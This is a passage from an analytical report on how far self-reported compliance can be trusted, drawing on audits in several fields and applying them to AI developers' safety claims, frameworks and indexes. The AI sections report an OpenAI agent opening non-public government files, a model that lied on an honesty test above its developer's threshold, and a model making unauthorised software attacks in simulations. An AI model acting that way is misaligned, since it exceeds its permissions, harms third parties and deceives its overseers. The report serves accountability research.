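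A target also encourages companies to work on whatever raises the percentage with the least effort. Suppose the developer in the earlier example had first failed four minor checks as well as the two critical ones, for an unweighted score of 14/20, or 70 percent. If each minor repair takes a week and each critical repair takes ten, the developer can reach 90 percent in four weeks without fixing either critical failure. Weights don't necessarily help. A minor repair adds one weighted point per week, but a critical repair adds only half a point per week, so the critical checks would need a weight above 10 before fixing them first raised the score faster.

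Minor repairs still have value, and a company may sensibly do quick jobs while it plans a difficult one. But if managers reward staff for the percentage alone, they can put off the difficult repair indefinitely.

### What to publish with the figure

A percentage can show how much of a fixed list a developer has completed and, as long as the scoring rule stays the same, whether that share is rising. It can help managers plan the remaining work. Regulators can also use it to compare developers if the list, scope, scoring rule and quality of evidence are the same for all. Low self-reported scores are often more credible than high ones, because a company has little to gain by reporting failures it doesn't have.

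The defence department already requires contractors to post some context with a score, including the assessment date, the systems covered and the date by which they expect to reach 110. They do not post the result for each requirement, so an official who sees a score of 105 can't tell whether the contractor has five minor gaps or has failed to limit access to authorised users.

For a reader to interpret an AI developer's percentage, the developer should publish at least:

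- the list of requirements, their weights and the scoring rule, with the version of each;
- the models, systems and internal uses covered, and what the developer left out and why;
- the number of requirements met, partly met, unmet and not applicable, with the reason for every exclusion or exception;
- every unmet critical requirement, any temporary protection and the expected date of repair;
- who judged the results, what evidence they examined and how much of it they tested themselves;
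- the date of the assessment, any important changes since then, and earlier scores recalculated under the current rule.

Some of these details could help an attacker. A developer shouldn't publish the location of an unprotected copy of its weights, but it can say that a critical weight-security requirement remains unmet and give the details to a regulator or auditor in confidence. If disclosing even that would be dangerous, the developer could withhold the percentage until it has fixed the fault.

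## What audits of self-reports have found in other fields

Measuring how often organisations misreport their own compliance, as MORSECORP did, requires comparing many self-reports with independent measures of the same thing. Researchers and government auditors have done this for defence contractors, national health systems, nursing homes and polluting factories. Most of the organisations overrated themselves, some slightly and some enormously, but a few groups reported accurately.

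These comparisons are an unrepresentative sample of self-reports. *Validity and Self-Reported Data* notes that social scientists use self-reported data widely but have rarely tried to check it. Auditors also tend to look where they suspect a problem, so published findings probably make self-reports in general seem less accurate than they are.

### Defence contractors' cybersecurity

Up to 2024, government assessors had verified defence contractors' compliance only in some cases, according to the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). The department's inspector general assessed nine contractors and found deficiencies at all of them, including weak passwords, missing multi-factor authentication and unprotected removable media (DoD OIG, 2019).

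According to *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls*, a summary by the defence industry association NDIA, the auditors selected 26 contractors but could evaluate only nine. If those nine were a random sample, deficiencies at all nine would imply that at least 72 percent of similar contractors had some. But this counts a contractor with one gap the same as one with twenty, so it is weak evidence of how insecure the contractors were.

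DoD OIG found similar faults in a 2022 audit. Five contractors had no automated controls on removable media, four did not disable accounts after long periods of inactivity, and one had no incident response plan. The auditors blamed the department's contracting officers, who had not verified compliance.

The 2019 audit came before contractors had to post scores, so it does not measure how many points they overrate themselves by. Enforcement cases give a few examples. In addition to the MORSECORP case, the contractor LOGZONE paid $507,144 in June 2026 to settle a false-claims case after giving itself a perfect score of 110 (Kiteworks, 2026). Such cases probably involve worse errors than usual, because prosecutors choose which ones to pursue.

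In a larger survey in May 2026, Merrill Research asked 302 defence contractors about their own scores. The survey was for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to such contractors. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the average score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026, while the share of scored contractors who were extremely or very confident in their score's accuracy fell from 89 to 65 percent.

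The two averages cover different groups. The share of respondents who had submitted a score rose from 42 percent in the previous edition (CyberSheath's *New Study Reveals Only 1% of Defense Contractors Fully Ready*, 2025) to 67 percent in 2026. If the firms that already had scores still averaged 33, the newcomers would have needed to average about 81 to raise the overall figure to 51. That seems too high for newcomers to explain the whole rise, but they could explain part of it.

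The fall in confidence doesn't prove that scores became less accurate. Contractors also said the requirements were easier to understand than a year earlier, and people who understand a requirement better may notice more reasons to doubt that they meet it. Many expected an outside assessment from November, which gave them a reason to look more closely.

A rival survey suggests the opposite. SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Report Finds CMMC Readiness Gap Among Defense Contractors* (2026) describes answers from 273 contractors in the days after the department suspended those assessments. Ninety-six percent were confident that their score would withstand review, although only 60 percent had a current one. Kiteworks didn't limit its figure to the "extremely or very" confident, and its respondents had just learned that the assessments were suspended. Both surveys' sponsors sell products to worried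 contractors, so neither is disinterested.

One result in the CyberSheath survey resembles an outside check. Of the contractors that had undergone a third-party assessment, 63 percent said they passed on the first attempt. Companies seldom pay for an assessment they expect to fail, and nearly all of these contractors had hired help to prepare, so the remaining 37 percent suggests that many firms misjudge their own readiness.

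### Countries' readiness for epidemics

Each year, under the International Health Regulations, governments score their own capacity to detect and control outbreaks. They can also volunteer for a Joint External Evaluation, in which outside experts and national officials score similar capacities together. *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compared 108 pairs of these assessments from 93 countries, with both assessments in a pair completed in the same calendar year between 2016 and 2023. All the researchers work for the World Health Organization (WHO), which runs both schemes.

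On a scale of 0 to 100, the countries scored themselves an average of 13 points higher than external evaluators did. Each level on the five-level scale is worth 20 points, so the average gap was about two-thirds of a level. The gap was widest, at more than 20 points, for early warning of outbreaks, emergency response and infection control.

The gap shrank from 20 points in 2016–17 to 8 in 2018–20 and 6 in 2022–23. In the last period, 25 of the 28 matched items showed no statistically significant difference, which makes this one of the better results for self-reporting. But that period had only 22 evaluations, too few to detect small differences reliably. Different countries also volunteered each time, which may explain part of the improvement. Seven of the ten evaluations from South-East Asia, the region with the largest average gap, came from the first period.

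Better wording is the most likely cause of the remaining improvement. In the early years, WHO's self-assessment questionnaire did not use the five levels, and the two tools had different aims. Later editions defined each level in steps. Bishowkarma and colleagues also suggest that officials may count a capacity because it exists, while outside teams ask whether it works. A country with a written plan for tracing an outbreak could therefore honestly give itself a high score and still get a low one from an outside team that asked to see the plan in use.

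Agreement between the two scores doesn't mean either is right. Bishowkarma and colleagues acknowledge that there is no gold standard for measuring this kind of capacity. Earlier studies also found no clear link between either score and how countries fared in the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Nursing homes

The US government rates nursing homes from one to five stars. Independent inspectors set a baseline, and in the early years the homes reported their own staffing and several measures of care. Excellent self-reported figures could add up to two stars. *Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016) compared the inspection stars and self-reported stars of 1,219 Californian homes from 2009 to 2013.

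The correlation between the homes' inspection results and their self-reports was only about 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Inspections and self-reports cover different aspects of care, so a modest correlation would be unsurprising even if every home were honest. Han and colleagues therefore also looked at complaints about the homes. Among homes with the same inspection rating, those that had raised their overall rating through self-reports did not differ significantly in quality from those that had not.

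The homes had a financial reason to improve their ratings. A three-star home earned an average profit of $10.44 per resident per day, compared with $16.88 for a five-star home, although better homes may also earn more for other reasons. Han and colleagues used a statistical model to class about 6 percent of the homes under suspicion as likely inflators. They also point out that self-reported stars rose over the five years while inspection stars stayed level. This difference is weaker evidence of inflation than it looks, because the government awards inspection stars on a curve within each state, so their distribution would barely change even if every home improved.

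Later researchers found a better test in hospital bills. When a resident breaks a hip, the nursing home must record the fall, and the hospital separately bills Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* (Sanghavi and Chen, 2023) matched the two records for 13,179 homes from 2011 to 2017. The homes had reported 60 percent of 98,669 falls with major injury and 68 percent of 39,894 serious pressure ulcers.

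The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) repeated the comparison for July 2022 to June 2023. In *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, it concluded that homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report the falls that auditors examined. The unreported share ranged from 21 percent in South Dakota to 64 percent in Washington, DC, according to the advocacy group LTCCC's newsletter, *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025).

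Uneven omissions distort a comparison more than uniform ones. If one home has ten serious falls and reports three, while another of the same size has five and reports them all, families will think the first is safer. If both had left out 40 percent, the published figures would be too low but would still rank the homes correctly.

Home health agencies did no better. Slides from LTCCC (2026) cite a 2023 finding that the agencies failed to report 55 percent of comparable falls accurately.

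### Toxic emissions

American factories report their releases of listed chemicals to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. They may estimate many of these amounts, so a plant can report a reduction just by changing how it calculates them. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared reported air emissions with concentrations measured at Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) monitors. For some of the large reductions that plants reported, nearby monitors showed no similar drop.

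Monitor readings can't show which plant misreported, because they also depend on the wind and on pollution from traffic and other factories. De Marchi and Hamilton therefore tried a second test, based on Benford's law. In many sets of numbers that span several orders of magnitude, the share that begin with the digit d is close to log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30 percent start with 1 and fewer than 5 percent start with 9. If the monitored concentrations follow this pattern but the reported emissions don't, people may have guessed, rounded or invented some of the reported figures.

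The test misses some serious errors, and a set of reports can pass even if every figure in it is wrong. If every plant reported half its true figure, the first digits would still follow the law, because multiplying all the numbers by a constant leaves the pattern unchanged.

Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, used the same law to study lead reports before and after a major change to the reporting rules in 2001. Their title describes the improvement as a puzzle. The result suggests that self-reporting can become more accurate without a monitor at every plant, although the test can't confirm that the reported amounts are right.

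### Two studies of voluntary schemes

Two well-known studies tested whether firms that volunteer for extra responsibility then behave better. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association set up after the 1984 Bhopal disaster. Members promised to follow codes on safety and pollution, but at first the association did not require outside verification or punish members that broke them.

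King and Lenox compared the toxic releases of members and other chemical firms, adjusting for plant size and type of business. They found no evidence that membership sped up improvement, and some evidence that members improved more slowly. Companies with poor records had good reason to join, since they could share the reputation of better ones without changing much. The study is limited by its emissions data, which came from the companies' own reports to the Toxics Release Inventory. Members that had become more thorough at reporting would have looked worse as a result.

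Michael Toffel and Jodi Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found better results for a different kind of self-report. The EPA reduces or waives penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. Toffel and Short found that companies that did this went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. Inspectors had meanwhile shifted attention away from them, and the results suggest that this leniency was justified.

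The studies are compatible because they looked at different kinds of statement. Joining Responsible Care was a general claim to be good, which a company could make easily. A company that disclosed a violation gave the EPA a specific admission to follow up and promised to fix the fault, and the EPA could inspect it anyway. A safety framework resembles the general claim, whereas an AI developer that reports a failure in its own monitoring is making a specific admission.

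### Why self-reports go wrong

If organisations misreported only through honest error, roughly as many would underrate themselves as overrate themselves. The average gaps in the health scores run in one direction, so random mistakes can't explain them. The hospital bills can't be tested this way because they show falls that homes left out but not falls that homes wrongly added. Some omissions may be innocent, for example if staff fill in the discharge form before the hospital has made a diagnosis. But Sanghavi and Chen counted only residents who returned to the same home within a day of leaving hospital, so the home had a good chance to learn what had happened.

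Vague items let honest people choose the interpretation that favours them. When rewriting an item narrows the gap between self-reports and audits, that is a sign that vagueness caused it. This happened for infection control after WHO separated two capacities it had previously scored together.

People can overstate their compliance even when the wording is clear, because they count work they expect to finish soon or assume that a control works since nobody has complained. Contractors who could not support their scores with evidence may still believe them. The 37 percent who did not pass their first outside assessment probably include many such contractors.

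In selective reporting, an organisation's individual statements may be true, but it leaves out damaging facts. The nursing homes are the closest match. For-profit homes and chains omitted falls most often, and homes with low reporting rates had slightly higher star ratings for self-reported quality but slightly lower ones from inspectors. The motive is clear, but statistics cannot establish what any member of staff intended. The homes were also not consistently secretive, as Sanghavi and Chen found that states whose homes reported more falls tended to report fewer pressure ulcers.

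A false report is fraud only if someone knew it was false, and proving that usually takes documents or witnesses. Fraud may account for less of the total error than the court cases suggest. About 70 percent of nursing homes reported fewer than 80 percent of their serious falls, so most of the underreporting would remain even if a few dishonest homes were removed.

### When self-reports were accurate

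*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Henrik Kleven and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with the Danish tax authority that included thorough audits of randomly chosen taxpayers. Their evasion was close to zero for income that an employer or bank also reported to the authority, but substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported.

| Self-report | Was the item clear? | Did anyone routinely compare it with a separate record? | Result |
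|---|---|---|---|
| Health capacity, 2016–17 | Often not | No | 20 points above the external score |
| Health capacity, 2022–23 | More often | No | 6 points above the external score |
| Serious falls in nursing homes | Yes | No | About 40 percent missing |
| Danish income that others also report | Yes | Yes | Almost no evasion |
| Danish income that nobody else reports | Less so | No | Substantial evasion |

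Clear wording was not enough to make the nursing homes' reports accurate, since they misreported even broken hips, which are easy to recognise. The existence of hospital bills wasn't enough either, because nobody routinely compared them with the homes' reports. Danish taxpayers had money at stake but still reported accurately where they knew the authority would notice a mismatch. A motive to misreport therefore matters much less when the reporter expects the report to be checked against a record that somebody else controls.

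Where the motive to misreport is weaker, better definitions alone may help a good deal. Countries face no fine for a low health score, and a government that wants foreign funding may even benefit from admitting a weakness. Reports that count against the reporter also deserve more trust, as with the violations that companies disclosed to the EPA. These conclusions come from comparing fields that differ in many ways. Only an experiment, such as one with pollution auditors in Gujarat, can isolate the effect of a single condition.

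### How far this carries over to AI

AI developers resemble the organisations that misreported in several ways. They hold most of the evidence, their requirements often use vague terms such as "adequate", and a good safety record can help them win customers or avoid regulation. These are reasons to expect overstatement, but they don't show how large it would be, so a developer's compliance percentage can't be corrected by subtracting the 13 points by which countries overrated themselves.

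With thousands of nursing homes to study, researchers could estimate the typical rate of omission and see which kinds of home did worst. The United States has only about five frontier developers. If an auditor checked one randomly chosen claim from each and found all five true, the share of false claims could still be as high as 45 percent. But with so few developers, a regulator could examine each one thoroughly, which no government could afford to do for 13,000 nursing homes.

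AI also changes faster than the schemes that assess it. WHO needed about six years and several editions to bring its two sets of scores close together. A frontier developer may release several models in one year, so by the time a definition is clear, it may no longer cover the most important risk.

The hardest difference is that a hospital bill shows that a resident fell, whether or not the home reports it, but no comparable record shows how close a model came to helping someone build a weapon. Self-reports on AI safety are therefore more like the health scores than the reports of falls. An AI developer and its auditor could come to agree on every item, as countries and their visitors nearly did, and the score might still not predict what happens in an emergency.

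Some of a developer's claims, like those on a tax return, can be checked against a second record. Timestamps can show whether a test took place before release, and a cloud company's bills can show how much computing power a training run used. For such claims, the Danish result is encouraging, provided that someone outside the developer receives the second record and compares it with what the developer reported.

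## How AI developers' claims fare under outside checks

Few outsiders have independent records to check an AI developer's reports against, so most rely on the developer's own publications or its answers to a questionnaire. Researchers have used this material to score companies' promises to governments, the claims in their model documentation and their safety frameworks. Fewer checks compare a company's conduct with its own rules. Most of the scores are low, but a low score can mean that a company did little, disclosed little or had promised little.

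### Promises to governments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies' promises included attacking their own models to find flaws, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights, and labeling AI-generated images and audio. The White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept them.

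Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the wording of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers separately scored each company on every indicator, making 480 judgements each. They used only documents that the companies had published by 31 December 2024. The average company satisfied 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 25, or 83 percent, and Apple did worst with four.

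Model-weight security had the lowest scores. Its three indicators cover cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven companies met none of them, Amazon and Google met one each, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI met two each, for a total of 8 out of 48 possible points, or 17 percent. The paper's results section also gives an average of 22.9 percent, which doesn't match the individual companies' results.

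A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept that part of its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish evidence, so a company could keep its promise on weight security without publishing evidence and still score zero. Some signatories also barely develop models of their own and have few weights to protect.

The commitment on labelling images and sound had the highest average score, 92 percent, partly because companies whose models don't generate either received full marks automatically. The average among the eight companies whose models do was 84 percent. A company with nothing to protect or label could therefore get no points for the commitment on protection and full marks for the one on labelling.

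The two scorers agreed on 363 of 480 judgements, or 76 percent. If each had said yes at random 53 percent of the time, they would have agreed on about half, so 76 percent is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues settled the remaining cases by discussion and attribute much of the disagreement to vague promises. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

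The scores also describe companies as of the end of 2024, before California, New York and Illinois passed their AI safety laws, so the scores are poor evidence of what any of these companies does now.

The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, took a more generous approach to an accord that 27 AI and social media companies signed in February 2024, which contained eight commitments on deceptive AI content in elections. Its *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) describes three opportunities the companies had to report their progress: a letter from a US senator, the accord's website, and a request from the Center. About 85 percent answered the senator, but only 12 of the 27 answered the Center. On average, the reports covered about two-thirds of the commitments.

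The Brennan Center accepted these statements without verifying them and gave each company the best rating it earned across the three opportunities. The top rating was "commitment met per self-report". Even so, many companies earned only partial ratings because they gave so little detail. The social media platform X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not explain what they did about it. Google named specific measures, including a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers, which a reader could confirm with the fund.

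Under the White House scoring, a company earns a point for publishing a description of a safeguard, whether or not staff follow it, and earns nothing for a duty it fulfils without publishing evidence. The score can therefore make a company look better or worse than it is. Suppose one company fulfils 24 of 30 duties but publishes evidence for only 18. Another fulfils 12, documents them all, and describes six more safeguards that exist only on paper. Both would score 18 out of 30, or 60 percent, although the first fulfils 80 percent of its duties and the second 40 percent.

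### Claims in model documentation

Developers make more specific claims in model cards, which describe a model's abilities, limits and tests. Two studies from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) examined whether these claims come with enough evidence for readers to judge them.

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and used a six-part rubric to judge whether someone could validate each claim using only the information released with it. Only 21 percent, or about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The others usually failed because the wording was ambiguous, the developer had not fully described the test procedure, or outsiders lacked access to what they would need to repeat the test. Chaudhury presents the study as a proof of concept. Even if the 61 claims had been a random sample, the verifiable share of all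 such claims could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 33 percent.

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project. Mahule judged 38.1 percent of them well supported and 20.1 percent unsubstantiated, with about 42 percent in between. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3 percent well supported and 28.1 percent unsubstantiated.

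The two studies used different samples and tests, so the two percentages don't show that developers in the larger study documented their claims better. The larger study is also weaker evidence about frontier developers, because anyone can post a model card on Hugging Face and the HELM reports come from outside evaluators. But both studies suggest that readers often have to take claims in model documentation on trust, and Mahule's study suggests that this is especially true of safety claims.

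Chaudhury measured whether readers could check 61 claims, but not how many of the claims were true. Some of the 13 verifiable claims could turn out to be false when somebody checks them. Even if all 13 held up, the share of true claims among the 61 could be anything from 21 to 100 percent, because a claim that readers can't check may still be true. For example, a developer might correctly report that its model refused 990 of 1,000 requests for help with a biological weapon, but keep the requests secret because an attacker could learn from them, so nobody outside could repeat the test.

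Secrecy of this kind may help explain why safety claims did worst in Mahule's study, although vague words such as "robust" would have the same effect. Either way, secrecy affects accuracy as well as trust, because a developer whose claims nobody can check has less reason to be careful, as did the Danish taxpayers whose income nobody else reported.

### What the frameworks promise

Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that scores company policies, compared the commitments in twelve developer safety frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) used 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

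These figures are low partly because the standard is demanding. AI developers have had a few years to develop their risk management, compared with decades for aviation and nuclear power. To find out what is feasible now, Stelling and colleagues calculated the score of a hypothetical framework that matched the best company on every criterion. It would score 54 percent, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

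The difference was largest for governance, where the best practices would earn 75 percent and the median company earned 20. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit. Companies don't need new science to appoint an auditor or a senior executive responsible for risk, since other industries have long done both. Scientific uncertainty is a better excuse for the weak results on risk tolerance, which is how much risk a company is prepared to accept. All twelve scored below 25 percent there, often because they used terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them.

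A low score shows that a company promised little or worded its promise too loosely for anyone to tell whether it was kept, not that the company broke a promise. Stelling and colleagues caution that they scored whether a commitment was present, not its quality, and that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. A company may hold internal audits that it leaves out of its framework, or promise audits and never hold them.

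Companies also have a legal reason to make fewer specific promises. A specific promise raises a company's score with outside reviewers, but under SB 53 it creates another way to break the law. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that Anthropic responded to this incentive. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate document to satisfy the law. By Gallagher's account, it is much thinner than the company's voluntary policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. An auditor who checked Anthropic against that document would probably find that it complied.

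Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, the watchdog group that filed the complaint against OpenAI in California, so it would be fair to ask for Anthropic's side. A company might reasonably want to try stricter rules without risking a million-dollar fine, and might stop trying them if it faced that risk. Either way, the text that a California regulator can enforce is weaker than the one that earns Anthropic most of its credit.

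### How far the indexes rely on companies' answers

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 13 companies for information and graded them on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their main models, from the training data to the effects on users. The average score was 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

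Some of the fall since 2024 may be due to changes in the index. The team revised its indicators for 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. But six companies it had graded before also scored lower, with drops ranging from 2 points for Amazon to 37 for Mistral, and a few withdrew information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power and energy used to build its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

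Wan and colleagues asked each company to submit a report on its own practices. Seven did, and the team researched the other six itself. The companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. Their staff know where to find the information and can publish what was previously secret. In 2024, companies released new information for the index on an average of almost 17 indicators each. Companies that are already open may also be more willing to write a report. Even so, Anthropic, which left the research to the team, outscored OpenAI, which wrote its own report.

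This reliance on companies does little harm in an index of transparency. The index measures whether a company has disclosed the size of its training run, for example, not whether the number is right. The index and the White House study aren't independent confirmation of each other, because Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both and the White House study borrowed its method from the index.

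Reliance on companies' own reports is a more serious problem for a safety index. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), experts graded companies in six areas, including risk assessment and governance, using public evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 and a 35-question survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Future of Life Institute states that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and must assume that their official reports are truthful. Companies disclose so little about how they protect their model weights that the index does not grade this.

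The four companies that did not answer the survey received the four lowest grades. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, they averaged 0.58, compared with 1.83 for the five that answered. This may be partly because companies with few safety measures had little to report, and partly because reviewers had less evidence about companies that did not answer. Taking part in the survey is also one of the index's 37 indicators, so declining counts directly against a company. But answering was not enough for a good grade. The Chinese developer Z.ai answered and scored 0.88, just above the 0.87 for Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer.

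Mistral came last. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, the company replied that the index does not suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. Some indicators fit such models badly, because a developer cannot easily stop people from removing safeguards from a model that runs on their own computers. But the three Chinese companies in the index also release open models, and all scored higher. The reviewers also wanted Mistral to publish a full safety framework, which it could do however it distributes its models.

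The grades also reflect the values of the people who designed the index. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could have excellent safeguards and still oppose a ban. The experts had no fixed weights for the indicators, and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't remove this indicator and recalculate the results.

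### When a release conflicts with the rules

A company's conduct is easiest to check when it involves public dates, such as when a developer released a model and when it published the model card. Ayobami (2025) points out in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a card, although it had committed to reporting its models' capabilities and limitations. Without the card, the public had no evidence that Google had run its safety tests before people began using the model, though the missing card did not prove that Google had skipped them.

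Gallagher describes three later releases that appear to conflict with the developer's own framework.

| Release | The developer's rule | What happened | The developer's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, 2025 | No release if a model lies more than 50 percent of the time on an honesty test called MASK | xAI released the model a week after publishing the rule, with a score of 71.9 percent | The model was for coding, so the threshold did not apply |
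| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | A "high" rating for cybersecurity requires safeguards against a model that pursues aims of its own | OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the rule covered only models that can also act alone for long periods |
| Google's update to Deep Think, February 2026 | New risk evaluations when performance rises materially | The update scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 for Gemini 3 Pro, with no new published evaluation | The update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, whose evaluation still applied |

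The xAI case is the clearest because xAI published both its limit and the model's score. xAI's defence depends on an exception for coding models, but Gallagher answers that losing control of a model is, if anything, a greater danger when the model carries out tasks by itself, as coding models often do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 percent, just under the limit. That score is weak evidence that the model met the rule, because on a test of 1,000 questions, a model with a true rate of 51 percent would score 49 percent or lower about one time in ten.

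OpenAI's case depends on how its framework is interpreted. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the framework was not ambiguous. Under OpenAI's interpretation, the safeguards depended on whether a model could act alone for long periods, which OpenAI said it had no robust way to evaluate. No independent body could settle the dispute before the model went on sale.

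The evidence against Google is less direct. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model since the update. If so, people used it for seven days while Google pointed to an evaluation of its predecessor. When Gallagher's group asked again, a spokesperson said that Google's additional evaluations had shown the model was safe to launch. That may well be true, but users could not have known it on the day of release.

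In all three cases the developer interpreted its own rule, and each interpretation allowed the release to go ahead. This doesn't prove bad faith, since people tend to find an interpretation reasonable when it suits them. In remarks that Gallagher quotes, Karnofsky, speaking as an insider, said Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the alternative was a costly slowdown. He added that he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements as a result.

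The three cases show that publishing a rule in advance lets outsiders catch a possible breach. xAI's rule was the most precise of the three, which made the apparent breach easy to spot. If a company had promised only to "consider" honesty, critics would have had nothing to compare its conduct against. The cases cannot show how often developers break their own rules, because the Midas Project looks for violations and nobody has counted the releases that complied.

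### Incidents that come to light late

Outsiders can compare a model's release date with the date on its model card, but they may not know that an incident has happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to the Australian government. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, at least 72 days after the event and at least ten days after learning of it.

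OpenAI failed to notice the incident in the weeks before August, possibly because of gaps in its monitoring at the time. After August, the delay in telling the government depended on decisions at the company. A company can reasonably establish the facts before telling a government that someone has opened its files, but in the meantime the government cannot protect those files or find out what else the agent reached.

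Reporting deadlines usually address only the delay between discovering an incident and reporting it. A 72-hour limit like New York's has no effect until the company discovers the incident, and it applies only if the incident meets the law's definition. Shortening the delay before discovery would require better monitoring.

The late discovery also shows that an honest self-report can be wrong. If OpenAI had published a list of known incidents in July, it could have left this one out in good faith. Outside graders would have missed it too. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the incident could not affect the grades it published in July.

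One case is too few to estimate a typical delay. Even an average over many disclosed cases would tend to be too short, because it would leave out the incidents with the longest delays, which nobody has found or reported yet. A company that improves its monitoring may also report more incidents and so look worse than a company that notices nothing.

### Organisations that use AI

Organisations that use AI can overrate themselves too. Australia's Responsible AI Index for 2024, commissioned by the government's National AI Centre, surveyed 413 executives responsible for AI in fields such as finance, health and retail. Seventy-eight percent of their organisations believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but only 29 percent were, by the index's measure. On average, the organisations had adopted 12 of the index's 38 responsible AI practices.

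The executives supplied both the general opinion and the answers about specific practices, and nobody inspected their systems. The 49-point gap is therefore a difference between two self-reports, not between a self-report and an outside record such as a hospital bill. It suggests that people give less flattering answers to specific questions than to general ones, much as countries' health scores moved closer to outside scores after the World Health Organization spelled out what each level required.

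The real position could be worse than 29 percent if the executives also exaggerated their use of specific practices, or better if many of the organisations use AI only for minor tasks and don't need most of the 38 practices. A shop that uses AI to draft product descriptions has less need for a formal appeals process than a bank that uses it to refuse loans. Even so, a regulator relying on a survey would learn more by asking whether an organisation keeps a record of its AI systems than by asking whether it is responsible.

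### Security and confidentiality as reasons for silence

Developers have reasons to withhold some of the evidence that outside checkers want. *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) lists trade secrets, privacy and security as common justifications for limiting outsiders' access to AI systems. The security argument is strongest for model weights, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief get past them. Wang and colleagues accept the security argument and add that a company may not be free to reveal what it has shared with a government or another company.

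Companies could meet the weight-security indicators without describing their security in detail. Anthropic earned a point for stating that it has an insider-risk programme. OpenAI and Microsoft earned theirs by saying that they keep models in a secure research environment and control who has access. Each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose as much without giving an attacker useful information.

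Security is a poor explanation for some of the other low scores. Half of the 16 companies scored zero on the White House commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws. A company with such a scheme has good reason to advertise it, because outsiders can't respond to an offer they haven't heard of, so a zero is fairly good evidence that the company had no suitable scheme at the time. The same applies to a missing safety framework, since a company that had written one would gain little by hiding it.

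A company's silence about a safety measure is strong evidence of inaction if publishing would benefit the company and carry little risk, but weak evidence if publishing would be dangerous. Most details of model-weight security are dangerous to publish, and companies scored lowest on this subject. A zero there could mean that a company has good defences it won't describe, or that it has hardly any. To find out, someone would have to inspect the defences from inside the company, under terms that let them report a failure without revealing how to exploit it.

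## What developers' progress figures show about safety

Besides compliance figures, which describe a developer's position on one date, developers publish figures meant to show that their models are getting safer over time. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning it more reliably did what people wanted and allowed. Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that in simulations Astra made unauthorised attacks on other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results could be correct, because OpenAI and AISI ran different tests.

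### Four kinds of progress figure

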